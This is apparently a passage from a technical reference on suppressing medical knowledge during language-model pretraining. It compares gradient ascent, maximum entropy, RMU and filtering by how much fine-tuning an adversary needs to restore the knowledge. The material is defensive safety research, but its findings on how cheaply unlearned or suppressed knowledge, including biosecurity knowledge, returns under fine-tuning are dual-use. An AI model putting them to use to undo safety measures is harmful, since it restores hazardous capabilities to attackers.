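A developer can change the suppression strength, c, to trade general ability for resistance. Glarou and Jaggi measured this trade-off with four values of c at each of three model sizes.

| Parameters | Values of c |
|---|---|
| 113 million | 2.5, 3.8, 5, 6 |
| 224 million | 1.9, 2.9, 3.8, 4.8 |
| 521 million | 2, 3, 3.7, 5 |

The three curves have the same shape. At low strengths, raising c makes the medical knowledge considerably harder to restore and increases general loss only slightly. At higher strengths, raising c continues to damage general ability but adds little resistance. Larger models get more resistance for the same general loss, and their resistance reaches a higher level before it levels off.

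The earlier calculation about shared contexts suggests a reason for the bend. Retained text reinforces highly distinctive medical terms so little that even weak suppression outweighs it. Stronger suppression mostly extends to words that retained text also uses, so the extra damage is to general ability. Glarou and Jaggi did not test this explanation, and it ignores how the optimiser rescales the updates.

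These curves are only a rough guide to the main runs. The models used for the curves started suppression 60 per cent of the way through pretraining and took a suppression step every 20 updates, while the main runs started at the first update and took one every 50. The main runs had a worse trade-off than the curves at the two smaller sizes and came close to the curve at 521 million parameters. There is no curve for the largest model, so it is unknown whether its suppression strength of 3 is before or past the bend.

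Two runs of the smallest model are closer to the main setting because both took a suppression step every 50 updates. The weaker run used c = 2 and started 5 per cent of the way through training. It raised general loss by about 0.01, and restoring the medical knowledge took 1.7 times as much fine-tuning as it did for the filtered model. The stronger run used c = 5 and started at the first update. It raised general loss by about 0.05 and took 3.1 times as much fine-tuning. Because of rounding, the smaller increase could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02, but the added loss probably grew faster than the suppression strength.

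A developer would have to pretrain several models to find a good suppression strength, and that search could take far more compute than the suppression steps. Searching with small models would take less, but the best value may not carry over to large ones, as suggested by the fact that c had to be lowered from 5 to 3 at a billion parameters.

### Does suppression slow learning?

Suppression could slow learning by adding compute to each training run, by reducing how much the model learns from each token of retained text, or by making the finished model slower to learn the target domain. These effects differ greatly in size, and a developer wants only the last one.

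The added compute, about 2 per cent, makes little difference. Training the filtered 521-million-parameter model on 2 per cent more data to equalise compute would lower its loss by less than 0.004, according to the scaling law used below.

The effect on each token is much larger. The calculation below roughly estimates how much less text a filtered model could train on and still match the suppressed model's general loss. This estimate is this reference's own, and Glarou and Jaggi do not report one.

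Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula for the final loss L of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last is the loss from having too little data. Suppression changes neither N nor D, so the estimate treats the added loss as if it came from a shortage of data.

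The 521-million-parameter model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, which makes its data term

410.7 / (10.4 billion)^0.28 ≈ 0.643.

Suppression added 0.06, for a total of 0.703. To get a data term of 0.703 without suppression, the filtered model would need a fraction

(0.643 / 0.703)^(1/0.28) ≈ 0.73

of the tokens, or about 7.6 billion. Suppression therefore cost as much general ability as throwing away 27 per cent of the training data. For the largest model, which trained on 20.6 billion tokens, the data term is 0.532, the added loss is 0.03 and the equivalent cut in data is 18 per cent.

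In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later reconstructed much of the data behind the formula and found that its published constants fit poorly. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents worsened the fit. Their fit replaces the data term with 2,085.43 / D^0.3658. The two versions give quite different losses but nearly the same answer here.

| Parameters | Loss added by suppression | Data lost, original constants | Data lost, corrected constants |
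|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.05 | 16% | 15% |
| 224 million | 0.05 | 19% | 19% |
| 521 million | 0.06 | 27% | 29% |
| 1,030 million | 0.03 | 18% | 20% |

Each added loss is the difference between two rounded figures, so rounding alone means 0.06 could be anything from 0.05 to 0.07, which corresponds to 23 to 31 per cent of the data. For the largest model, the range is 12 to 23 per cent.

A bigger problem is that the formula may not apply to these models. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to a different mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and used a different tokeniser. They also report that it fits less well for runs with little compute, and all of Glarou and Jaggi's models were trained with little compute.

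The effect of filtering provides a crude check on the formula. A filtered model sees 25 per cent more retained text than an unfiltered one. If the removed documents taught nothing useful about general text, the formula predicts that filtering would lower general loss by about 0.04 at 521 million parameters. The actual drop was 0.02, which is the right order of magnitude. A smaller drop makes sense because models also learn English from medical pages, but it could also mean that loss falls more slowly with data in these models than in those of Hoffmann and colleagues. In that case, a loss difference of 0.06 would correspond to even more data than the table suggests.

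Across the first three sizes, at the same suppression strength, the added loss hardly changes, but the share of training data it is equivalent to wasting rises from 16 to 27 per cent. Larger models have already made the easy improvements, so they need more text to lower their loss by another 0.05. If suppression wasted 16 per cent of the tokens at every size, the added loss would have fallen from 0.05 in the smallest model to about 0.03 at 521 million parameters. Resistance grew much faster over the same range, so the trade-off still improved, but a developer shouldn't assume that the loss of general ability shrinks as models grow.

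Making up for the loss takes more data than one might expect from the percentages, because each additional token helps less than the last. The formula implies that the 521-million-parameter model would need about 42 per cent more text to bring its general loss back to that of the filtered model, and the largest model about 23 per cent more. These estimates assume that suppression would add the same amount of loss in a longer run, but it might add more or less.

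Rathi and Radford used a related method to measure the effect of filtering on medicine. They plotted the losses of their own unfiltered models against training compute, then used the plot to find how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly as a filtered one. Token filtering made their largest model as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. This method would measure harm to general ability better than a formula borrowed from other work, but it needs the actual losses of the unfiltered models, and Glarou and Jaggi report general loss only as a difference. The Hoffmann formula, if model size and data shrink in proportion, implies that suppression wastes roughly 30 per cent of the compute at 521 million parameters and 20 per cent in the largest model. This is tiny compared with the 7,000-fold reduction for medicine, but it would be a serious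 expense on a large training run.

Slower learning is only one interpretation of the gap in general loss that Glarou and Jaggi measured at the final checkpoint. The model may have learned less from every batch of retained text and fallen steadily further behind. Or each suppression step may have set it back by about the same amount each time, with the next 50 updates repairing most of the damage. The last suppression step came no more than about 50 updates before the end of training, when the learning rate had dropped to a tenth of its peak, so some of the gap may be damage that further training would have repaired. Loss curves for the whole of training would help to distinguish these cases, as would a few hundred updates without suppression at the end. If the gap closed quickly during those updates, the estimates in terms of data would greatly overstate the harm.

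The method is meant to slow learning of the target domain after training. An adversary needed about 20 times as much medical text to bring the largest suppressed model to the unfiltered model's loss as was needed after filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models only on PubMed, so developers don't yet know whether a suppressed model would also be slower to learn other subjects, such as law or a new programming language.

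## Is the targeted knowledge removed, or only slower to return?

Researchers call knowledge "removed" if it is gone from the model and "suppressed" if it is only hidden. The name of Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps doesn't establish which of the two they achieve. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, suggests that hiding knowledge may be enough as long as the model doesn't reproduce it in expected use. This standard gives little assurance to a developer who publishes the weights, because other people can then use the model in ways the developer didn't expect.

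Fine-tuning a model on text that doesn't contain the targeted knowledge is a good way to test whether the knowledge is still there. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) did this with TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to unlearn some of the authors and then fine-tuned it only on material about the others. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly given the preceding words. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.086 to 0.284 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and from 0.105 to 0.412 after unlearning with RMU. A model that had never seen the targeted authors stayed at about 0.06. The fine-tuning text could not have taught the model about those authors, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

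Results like these explain why *SoK* concludes that gradient ascent does not truly remove knowledge from a finished model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, places most gradient-based methods at the lowest of its three levels, where the knowledge no longer appears in ordinary answers but may remain in the weights.

These conclusions don't carry over directly to suppression during pretraining, because a filtered model has learned much less medicine. EleutherAI's researchers argued for filtering because they expected attackers to find it much harder to elicit knowledge from a model that never learned it. Glarou and Jaggi's PubMed test shows whether suppression makes medicine harder to learn than filtering alone does, but it can't distinguish learning new medical knowledge from recovering old knowledge.

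### High loss before fine-tuning can mislead

Before any fine-tuning, RMU looked slightly more effective than suppression during pretraining at 521 million parameters. It raised the loss on medical exam questions by 5.10 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 4.79 for suppression. But undoing RMU took only 1.40 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, while undoing suppression took 13.53 times as much.

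The table gives the tokens to parity for each method, in millions of PubMed tokens, with the ratio to filtering in brackets.

| Parameters | Filtering | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | Suppression with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 (1.26×) | 0.17 (1.34×) | 0.39 (3.05×) |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 (1.51×) | 0.17 (1.43×) | 0.47 (4.07×) |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 (1.50×) | 0.16 (1.40×) | 1.58 (13.53×) |
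| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 (2.16×) | 0.15 (1.47×) | 2.09 (20.36×) |

RMU's advantage over filtering barely changes with model size, while suppression's grows with each increase in size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. After RMU, the loss on PubMed falls steeply at the start of fine-tuning and approaches the filtered model's loss. After suppression, it falls more gradually, and it stayed above the filtered model's loss for as long as they continued fine-tuning.

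One objection is that the models' starting points should be compared by PubMed loss rather than exam questions, because parity depends on that loss. The suppressed 521-million-parameter model started with a loss 11.10 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 3.28 for RMU, so it may have taken longer to reach parity only because it started further away.

Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with optimiser statistics count against this. When suppression and ordinary training shared their running averages of past gradients, the model's loss on PubMed was far higher before fine-tuning, but the model was no harder to fine-tune.

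| Model | Optimiser statistics | Increase in PubMed loss | Fine-tuning relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | Separate | 0.47 | 1.66× |
| 113 million, Muon | Shared | 10.99 | 1.62× |
| 224 million, AdamW | Separate | 8.11 | 3.35× |
| 224 million, AdamW | Shared | 25.23 | 2.47× |

Nearly all the extra loss from sharing disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a study of how reversible unlearning is in finished models, suggests how this can happen. Small changes near the logits can ruin a model's scores while leaving the underlying features intact. Fine-tuning can then remove an enormous loss by correcting a small fault.

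The most direct control for timing is the post-hoc gradient ascent run at 521 million parameters, which raised general loss about as much as suppression during pretraining did. Undoing it took only 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering, or 1.04 times as much when the ascent used a different optimiser.

At that amount of general loss, late ascent added almost no resistance to relearning. This doesn't show that equally strong suppression is easier to undo when applied late, because the post-hoc run suppressed very little. Filtering alone accounts for 0.23 of its 0.47 increase in PubMed loss.

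The weakly suppressed 113-million-parameter model in the table above is a closer match, since its PubMed loss also rose by 0.47. It took 1.66 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model to relearn the knowledge. It resisted relearning better than RMU did at any size, although RMU raised PubMed loss several times as much at the two larger sizes. This only slightly favours early suppression, because the models differ in size and, at 113 million parameters, a ratio of 1.66 amounts to about two extra fine-tuning steps in a single run.

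### How much is twenty times as much?

Every model reached parity. The largest suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, or about 51 fine-tuning steps and 0.010 per cent of the text it saw in pretraining. Training on that many tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or roughly a minute on one data-centre GPU. The ratio of 20 is so large partly because the filtered model needed very few tokens.

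The resistance also does not clearly grow relative to the amount of text used in pretraining. Tokens to parity were 0.017 per cent of the pretraining tokens in the smallest suppressed model, then 0.010, 0.015 and 0.010 per cent as the models grew. An attacker needs more text for a larger model, but the developer has also trained it on more. The largest model was suppressed at a weaker setting, so its share might have been higher at full strength.

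Still, 2.09 million tokens seems too little text to learn medicine from. If about 9 per cent of the original corpus was medical, as the classifier's figures imply, the largest unfiltered model was trained on nearly 1.9 billion medical tokens, about 900 times as many. So parity on PubMed probably doesn't mean that the fine-tuned model has learned as much medicine.

A plausible reason for the gap is that the unfiltered model trained on educational web pages, not PubMed articles. Fine-tuning gives the attacked model practice with the vocabulary, layout and style of medical journals, which can make up for facts it doesn't know. The largest filtered model started only 0.21 above the unfiltered model on PubMed, so it didn't need to improve much. Glarou and Jaggi's exam questions roughly indicate how much medical knowledge was still missing.

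### What remains at parity

For the three smaller model sizes, Glarou and Jaggi measured medical task loss at the first checkpoint where each model's PubMed loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The figures below are increases over the unfiltered model. The figures from before fine-tuning differ slightly from the earlier averages because they come only from the final pretraining checkpoint.

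| Method | 113M before | 113M at parity | 224M before | 224M at parity | 521M before | 521M at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.36 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.40 | 2.14 | 2.54 | 2.29 | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| RMU | 3.58 | 1.54 | 3.79 | 1.43 | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Suppression | 3.91 | 2.84 | 4.27 | 2.71 | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on PubMed but did not get better at medical questions. On the exams, they remained as far behind the unfiltered model as before, or slightly further. Matching the unfiltered model on PubMed is therefore weak evidence that medical knowledge has returned, even for filtering, the baseline for every other result.

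Fine-tuning removed almost all of RMU's extra loss. At 521 million parameters, about four steps reduced the RMU model's loss from 5.35 to 1.63, close to the filtered model's 1.54. This is what one would expect if RMU had mostly disrupted the model's outputs and removed little knowledge beyond what filtering had already kept out.

The suppressed models also recovered a lot, but at parity they were still behind the filtered ones on medicine, by 1.45, 1.39 and 0.78 from the smallest model to the largest. The models also got worse at general questions during fine-tuning. At 521 million parameters, general task loss at parity was 0.71 above the unfiltered model after suppression and 0.15 above it after filtering. That gap of 0.56 is about 70% as large as the medical gap, so much of what looks like missing medical knowledge in this model may be a broader loss of skill at answering questions. The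 suppressed model had been trained on 13 times as much journal text by then, which could have caused some of that loss. In the smallest model, the gap was only 0.29 on general questions compared with 1.45 on medicine, so most of its deficit does seem specific to medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the models at the two largest sizes well beyond parity, to 8 million tokens for the 521-million-parameter models and 16 million for the billion-parameter models. The suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones on medical questions to the end, by a wider margin at the larger size. But by then they were no worse than the models trained with token filtering, which had reached PubMed parity far sooner. Their scores converged with those of the token-filtered models earlier at the larger size, perhaps because Glarou and Jaggi hid more tokens there. Each curve comes from one fine-tuning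 run.

At a billion parameters, a model trained with suppression needs nine times as much fine-tuning as one trained with token filtering to reach PubMed parity, but it has no visible advantage on medical questions after 16 million tokens. A developer who cares about what an adversary's model can eventually answer should give more weight to the longer runs than to the ratio of 20.

### Why early suppression might be harder to undo

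*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why post-hoc unlearning wears off so quickly. Most unlearning objectives constrain a model's current outputs. Later fine-tuning follows the gradient of a different loss on new text, and nothing in the unlearning objective makes that gradient small.

Their proposition concerns a single fine-tuning step. Let S be a score for the forbidden ability, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the released weights, and η the step size. If S varies smoothly and its slope is at most L, the step changes the score by

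ΔS ≤ ηL‖Πg‖ + O(η²).

Here Πg is the part of g in the directions that affect the score, and O(η²) stands for terms that become negligible when the step is small. Making Πg small limits how much the ability can grow in one step, but driving S to zero does not limit Πg.

Two models that give the same answers can relearn at different speeds. Suppose each model has two weights, w and u, and its output on a medical question is wu. An adversary fine-tunes the model to output 1 by minimising ½(wu − 1)² with learning rate η. One released model has w = 0 and u = 1, and another has w = 0 and u = 0.1. Both output zero, so testing their answers cannot distinguish them. The first step of fine-tuning sets w to ηu and leaves u unchanged, so the output becomes ηu², which is η for the first model and 0.01η for the second.

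Li and colleagues analyse only one training step, and the hundredfold difference doesn't last beyond it. As w grows, the gradient on u grows too, so the slower model speeds up. With small steps, it needs only about five times as many as the faster model to reach an output of 0.5. The proposition also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas both teams used optimisers that rescale gradients.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on TOFU's retained authors but not on the 20 target authors, so it had nothing about them to unlearn. They applied four post-hoc unlearning methods using four facts about each target author, then fine-tuned the resulting models on eight other facts per author. Fine-tuning raised extraction strength by similar amounts from very different starting scores, from 0.112 to 0.326 with NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU.

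They then looked for the internal channels involved in this learning. In a short trial run on the four facts, they identified the channels that changed most. Those channels also tended to change most when the model learned the other eight facts, with a rank correlation of 0.617. Blocking updates to the top 10 per cent of channels in each layer reduced the gain in extraction strength by 24 per cent, more than blocking the same number at random. Updates to these channels therefore contribute to learning, but about three quarters of the gain occurred without them.

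Gradient-sealed unlearning, which builds on this result, works on gates inside the network. Each gate multiplies the gradient passing through it by the gate's slope, which is close to zero when the gate's input is very negative. The method trains the network to make the inputs to selected gates more negative on forbidden text. In Qwen3.5-2B, it lowered the average slope of these gates by about 23 per cent, but ten rounds of fine-tuning reversed most of the reduction.

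Its results are mixed as evidence for the mechanism. Extraction strength stayed below that of the undefended model throughout, ending at 5.4 per cent compared with 6.9 per cent. But it rose by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the undefended model, so the treated model started lower but did not learn more slowly. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, defended with different facts from those the attacker used, extraction strength reached 92.9 per cent after five rounds, compared with 90.9 per cent with no defence. On the WMDP biosecurity questions, output suppression with RMU did nearly as well as gradient sealing. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 34.8 per cent with RMU, 34.1 per cent with gradient sealing and 65.4 per cent with no defence. Each of these results comes from a single run.

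Glarou and Jaggi did not test this explanation. They measured neither the gradients during fine-tuning nor the model's internal representations, and they leave the reason for the resistance to future work. Gradient ascent during pretraining also acts only on the model's current outputs, and its loss has no term that favors small gradients later. If it blocks the ways the model could learn medicine, that is a side effect of hundreds of suppression steps interleaved with ordinary training.

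A suppressed model gives medical words very low probabilities, so fine-tuning pushes their logits up at close to full strength. The model's resistance to relearning must therefore arise further back in the network, where the gradient may shrink as it propagates or where the features that would make it useful may be missing.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) traces the weakness of post-hoc unlearning to neurons that appear during unlearning and mask the knowledge instead of erasing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that relearning restores those directions first. In both accounts, unlearning makes only a shallow change, which fine-tuning can reverse. Suppression that starts with the first training update might avoid this because the model builds its features while the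 suppression is active.

The *Bitter Lessons* post argued that knowledge returns because most methods barely change the weights. Chen and colleagues argue that which weights change matters more. They scored each unlearned model by how much its changes fell on weights important for the forgotten text and avoided those important for the retained text. Across 30 models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much knowledge returned after fine-tuning, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. They explain the correlation by noting that a weight can't change during fine-tuning if its input is inactive on the fine-tuning text. That protection weakens when the adversary has text from the target domain, as Glarou and Jaggi's did. Chen and colleagues' score also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, which doesn't exist when suppression starts at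 the model's first update.

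## Does maximum entropy work as well as gradient ascent?

Maximum entropy probably works less well than gradient ascent in the one setting where anyone has compared them during pretraining. All the suppressed models in the last two sections were trained with gradient ascent. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other objectives in their smallest model, including maximum entropy. Gradient ascent made medical knowledge hardest to restore for a given rise in general loss. They plotted the maximum entropy result but did not tabulate it, so the most useful number comes from a closely related objective.

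### Seven objectives in one small model

The comparison used models with 113 million parameters and the AdamW optimiser. Suppression steps began 5 per cent of the way through pretraining and came once every 50 updates, about 130 in all. The main runs penalised every token in the medical documents, but this comparison penalised only the tokens that a classifier selected as medical, about 73 per cent of the total.

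Two of the objectives use medical text to distill from a teacher model that is bad at medicine by design. In past-self distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model from early in training, and in small-model distillation, it is a separate 61-million-parameter model trained on the filtered corpus. V is again the vocabulary size.

| Objective | Effect on a prediction in medical text | Strengths tested |
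|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Lowers the observed token without limit | 2, 2.5, 3, 4 |
| Truncated ascent | Lowers the observed token until it falls below 1/V | 2, 3 |
| Local entropy | Pulls the 5,000 largest logits towards the mean | 2 |
| Maximum entropy | Pulls every token towards 1/V | 2 |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | Pulls the observed token towards 1/V | 2, 3 |
| Past-self distillation | Copies the model's own early predictions | 2, 3 |
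| Small-model distillation | Copies a smaller model's predictions | 2, 3 |

The evidence on maximum entropy is limited. Glarou and Jaggi tested it at one strength, in one pretraining run at the smallest size, and attacked the resulting model with one fine-tuning run. They tested gradient ascent at four strengths, and maximum entropy might have done better at a strength they didn't try.

Results on finished models suggest that the settings matter a lot. Zhu and colleagues used maximum entropy to remove biosecurity knowledge, searching over four learning rates and four loss weights. With text from a synthetic textbook, Mistral-7B's score on hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 67.5 to 48.8 per cent, and its trivia score fell from 56.8 to 42.6. The same synthetic text barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's hazardous-knowledge score, which went from 72.8 to 72.7 per cent, although expert-written text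 lowered it to 47.1.

Glarou and Jaggi then tested the two objectives they call best-performing, gradient ascent and past-self distillation, at 224 million parameters, each at a strength of 4. They say the advantage of gradient ascent "appears to persist", and one run of each can't show much more than that. Their choice of objectives suggests that past-self distillation came second at the smaller size.

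### Copying an untrained model

Past-self distillation minimises KL(p‖t), where p is the model's prediction and t is the teacher's. If t is uniform, this is the maximum entropy loss, log V − H. An untrained network predicts almost uniformly, so using one as the teacher should give nearly the same objective. Glarou and Jaggi tabulated a run with an untrained teacher, using the same strength, start time and interval as in their maximum entropy run.

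They also tried a rolling teacher, in which the model produced by each suppression step becomes the teacher for the next. This teacher keeps up with the model's general abilities, but any medical knowledge that survives one step passes into all later teachers. The figures are relative to the filtered model.

| Teacher | Increase in general loss | Fine-tuning needed to restore medicine |
|---|---|---|
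| Untrained model | 0.08 | 1.04× |
| Model after 5 per cent of pretraining | 0.09 | 1.42× |
| Rolling teacher | 0.10 | 1.45× |

Copying the untrained model reduced general ability nearly as much as copying the other teachers did, but added almost no resistance. The filtered model reached parity after 0.27 million tokens, or between six and seven fine-tuning steps, so the extra 4 per cent from copying the untrained model is about a quarter of a step. Copying the teacher from 5 per cent of the way through training added nearly three steps. The difference between that teacher and the rolling one is too small to be meaningful.

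Gradient ascent did better than maximum entropy for the same increase in general loss. On selected medical tokens, with the same model size and optimiser, ascent added 0.09 to general loss and took 1.81 to 1.96 times as much fine-tuning as filtering, or five to six extra steps, depending on how strictly the classifier chose the tokens. Ascent also uses slightly less compute, adding about 2 per cent to pretraining compared with 2.7 per cent for past-self distillation, which needs an extra pass through the teacher.

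If maximum entropy behaves like the untrained teacher, it matters less that it was tested at only one strength. A weaker setting would have almost no resistance to lose, and a stronger one would probably raise general loss above 0.08. To match gradient ascent, the stronger setting would have to gain nearly all of its resistance while adding only another 0.01 to general loss. That could happen if resistance rises sharply above some threshold, but nobody has tested this.

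Glarou and Jaggi label the run with the 5 per cent teacher "top 1,024 tokens", presumably because its loss covered only the most likely tokens. They don't say whether the run with the untrained teacher had the same restriction. If it did, that run flattened only part of the prediction and approximates maximum entropy less closely.

### Why might ascent do better?

Glarou and Jaggi's tentative explanation is that gradient ascent makes the observed medical token less likely without specifying what should replace it, while ordinary pretraining teaches the model to make useful predictions on other text. The other objectives also assume something about what the model should predict on medical text, and these assumptions don't seem to help.

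Their own results only partly fit this. Like full ascent, truncated ascent doesn't prescribe a replacement, yet it had a worse trade-off. Past-self distillation prescribes a probability for every token and was apparently the runner-up. Changing its teacher also changed its result from 1.04 to 1.42, although both versions prescribe every token's probability. The choice of replacement seems to matter more than whether the objective prescribes one.

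The earlier formula for contexts shared by medical and retained text suggests a problem with a uniform target. In the same invented example, the rare medical term makes up one in a million tokens of retained text, while uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens would give it a probability of 20 in a million. The table shows the term's probability at the optimum, in millionths, for two weights on the suppression loss. The maximum entropy row assumes the prediction has an entropy of about 3.

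| Treatment of medical text | Weight 1 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cross-entropy to a uniform target | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximum entropy | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | Pushed towards zero | 0.5 |

Filtering already lowers the term's probability below what uniform guessing would give, so both uniform objectives raise it. At full weight, they double it. Only gradient ascent lowers the probability further than filtering does.

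The same reasoning fits several other results. Truncated ascent skips any token whose probability is already below 1/V, so it would leave this term's probability where filtering put it. Uniform-target self-distillation would raise that probability. A teacher that has learned word frequencies from the filtered corpus would give the term a probability of roughly one in a million, so copying the teacher does no harm. Copying it would also still lower the probability of terms that the main model had learned to predict in medical contexts.

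So the advantage of gradient ascent may come from rare, distinctive words, which only gradient ascent keeps suppressing. Glarou and Jaggi did not check which tokens account for the difference. The calculation also covers only the model's predictions before fine-tuning, and their experiments with shared optimiser statistics showed that these predictions can be a poor guide to how fast a model relearns.

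### What happens in finished models

Maximum entropy does better in tests on finished models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* compared it with gradient difference and RMU as ways to produce a teacher for distillation. The team pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also tried to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model while keeping addition and subtraction. They tested eight learning rates for each method in each setting.

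The table gives prediction loss for the languages and percentage accuracy for arithmetic. It uses the settings the team chose, with two exceptions. The RMU figures for language come from its lowest learning rate, which did the least damage to English. The gradient difference figures for arithmetic come from the setting closest to the maximum entropy result.

| | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
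|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.13 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum entropy | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 | 61.5 | 6.8 |

The Korean losses are consistent with the formulas for the two objectives. The model used the tokeniser from Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of about 12.45. The loss stopped almost exactly at that value under maximum entropy but continued to 35.13 under gradient difference, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token was below one in a quadrillion.

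Maximum entropy appears to damage English less, but much of that difference comes from the learning rate. At a lower rate, gradient difference also left English loss at 4.99, while Korean loss was still 31.58. The two methods are also about equal on arithmetic. RMU was clearly worse than both in these small models.

Maximum entropy was easier to tune. In the arithmetic model, raising the learning rate for gradient difference from 0.000007 to 0.000008 cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 83 to 1.5 per cent, and a rate of 0.00002 reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 18 per cent. With maximum entropy, accuracy on multiplication and division fell more gradually, from 12.8 to 1.3 per cent as the learning rate rose by half, although higher rates also destroyed the model. The team chose maximum entropy as the starting point for its main method in these two settings, citing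 its favourable trade-off.

Other comparisons on finished models don't give a consistent ranking. Zhai and colleagues argue that maximising entropy is better in principle than reversing the ordinary loss. The methods they tested on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, included one that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary. They measured forget quality (closeness to a retrained model) and utility, and higher is better for both.

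| Method | Llama-2-7B: forget quality | Llama-2-7B: utility | Llama-3.1-8B: forget quality | Llama-3.1-8B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Whole-vocabulary entropy | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Zhai and colleagues' method | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The entropy method preserved more utility than gradient difference in both models, but produced better forgetting in only one. NPO, a version of gradient ascent whose updates gradually weaken, outperformed the entropy method on every measure. Zhai and colleagues' own method did best, but Glarou and Jaggi used only its local entropy loss, without its protections for ordinary words, so their result is little evidence about the full method.

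*Unilogit* found that gradient ascent and maximum entropy both did much worse than its own method at making a model forget news articles. On a benchmark about famous people, with no retained text to train on, plain ascent came close to the best result. The paper suggests that ascent is viable as long as it has not gone too far. A few weak suppression steps with ordinary training in between might keep it from doing so.

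### Why the rankings differ

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* measured what each model had lost before anyone tried to restore it, while Glarou and Jaggi ranked objectives by how much fine-tuning it took to undo their effects. In the first study, models treated with gradient difference or maximum entropy relearned quickly until the team distilled them, so a good score in that comparison doesn't predict resistance to relearning.

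Languages are also easier to separate than related sciences. Korean text looks very different from English, so a model can predict uniformly on one and normally on the other. Medicine and biology share many contexts, and training a model to predict uniformly in those contexts also flattens useful predictions.

Distillation also changes what the objective needs to do, because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs and doesn't inherit damage that leaves them unchanged. A uniform prediction on Korean is suitable because it gives the student nothing about Korean to learn. The best students relearned almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, the team's gold standard.

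Glarou and Jaggi's model already trains on filtered text, and training it to copy a teacher with nearly uniform predictions on medical documents raised its resistance by only 4 per cent. Roger asked in the 2025 thread whether training on noise adds anything to skipping the harmful text. Near-uniform noise added almost nothing in this one small model.

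## Which training choices decide the collateral damage?

Keeping separate optimiser statistics for suppression and ordinary pretraining has by far the largest effect on collateral damage. When Glarou and Jaggi used shared statistics instead, the model became useless on biology text, although its general loss barely changed. Start time, filtering and the choice of tokens have smaller effects. All these comparisons use gradient ascent, and most were run only on the 113-million-parameter model. Each setting had only one pretraining run.

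### Sharing optimiser statistics

The table gives increases in loss over the unfiltered model. Biology means bioRxiv abstracts in subjects not close to medicine.

| Model | General, separate | General, shared | Biology, separate | Biology, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million, Muon | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.57 | 25.60 |
| 113 million, AdamW | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 14.13 |
| 224 million, AdamW | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.02 | 54.10 |

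A loss increase of 0.57 divides the typical probability of the right token by about 1.8, and an increase of 25.60 divides it by about 130 billion. Uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8, so the model with shared statistics predicts biology far worse than random guessing. Sharing statistics also didn't make relearning harder, as the earlier comparison showed for two of these models. In the third, the AdamW model with 113 million parameters, restoring medicine took 1.79 times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone when statistics were shared, and 1.93 times as much when they were separate.

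To see how one objective can affect the other's updates, it helps to write out AdamW's two running averages. If g is the latest gradient on a weight, they change by

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and the weight then moves by about −ηm/√v. The first moment, m, is the momentum, and the second moment, v, is the average squared gradient that AdamW uses to rescale its steps. β₁ and β₂ set how much of each old average survives an update.

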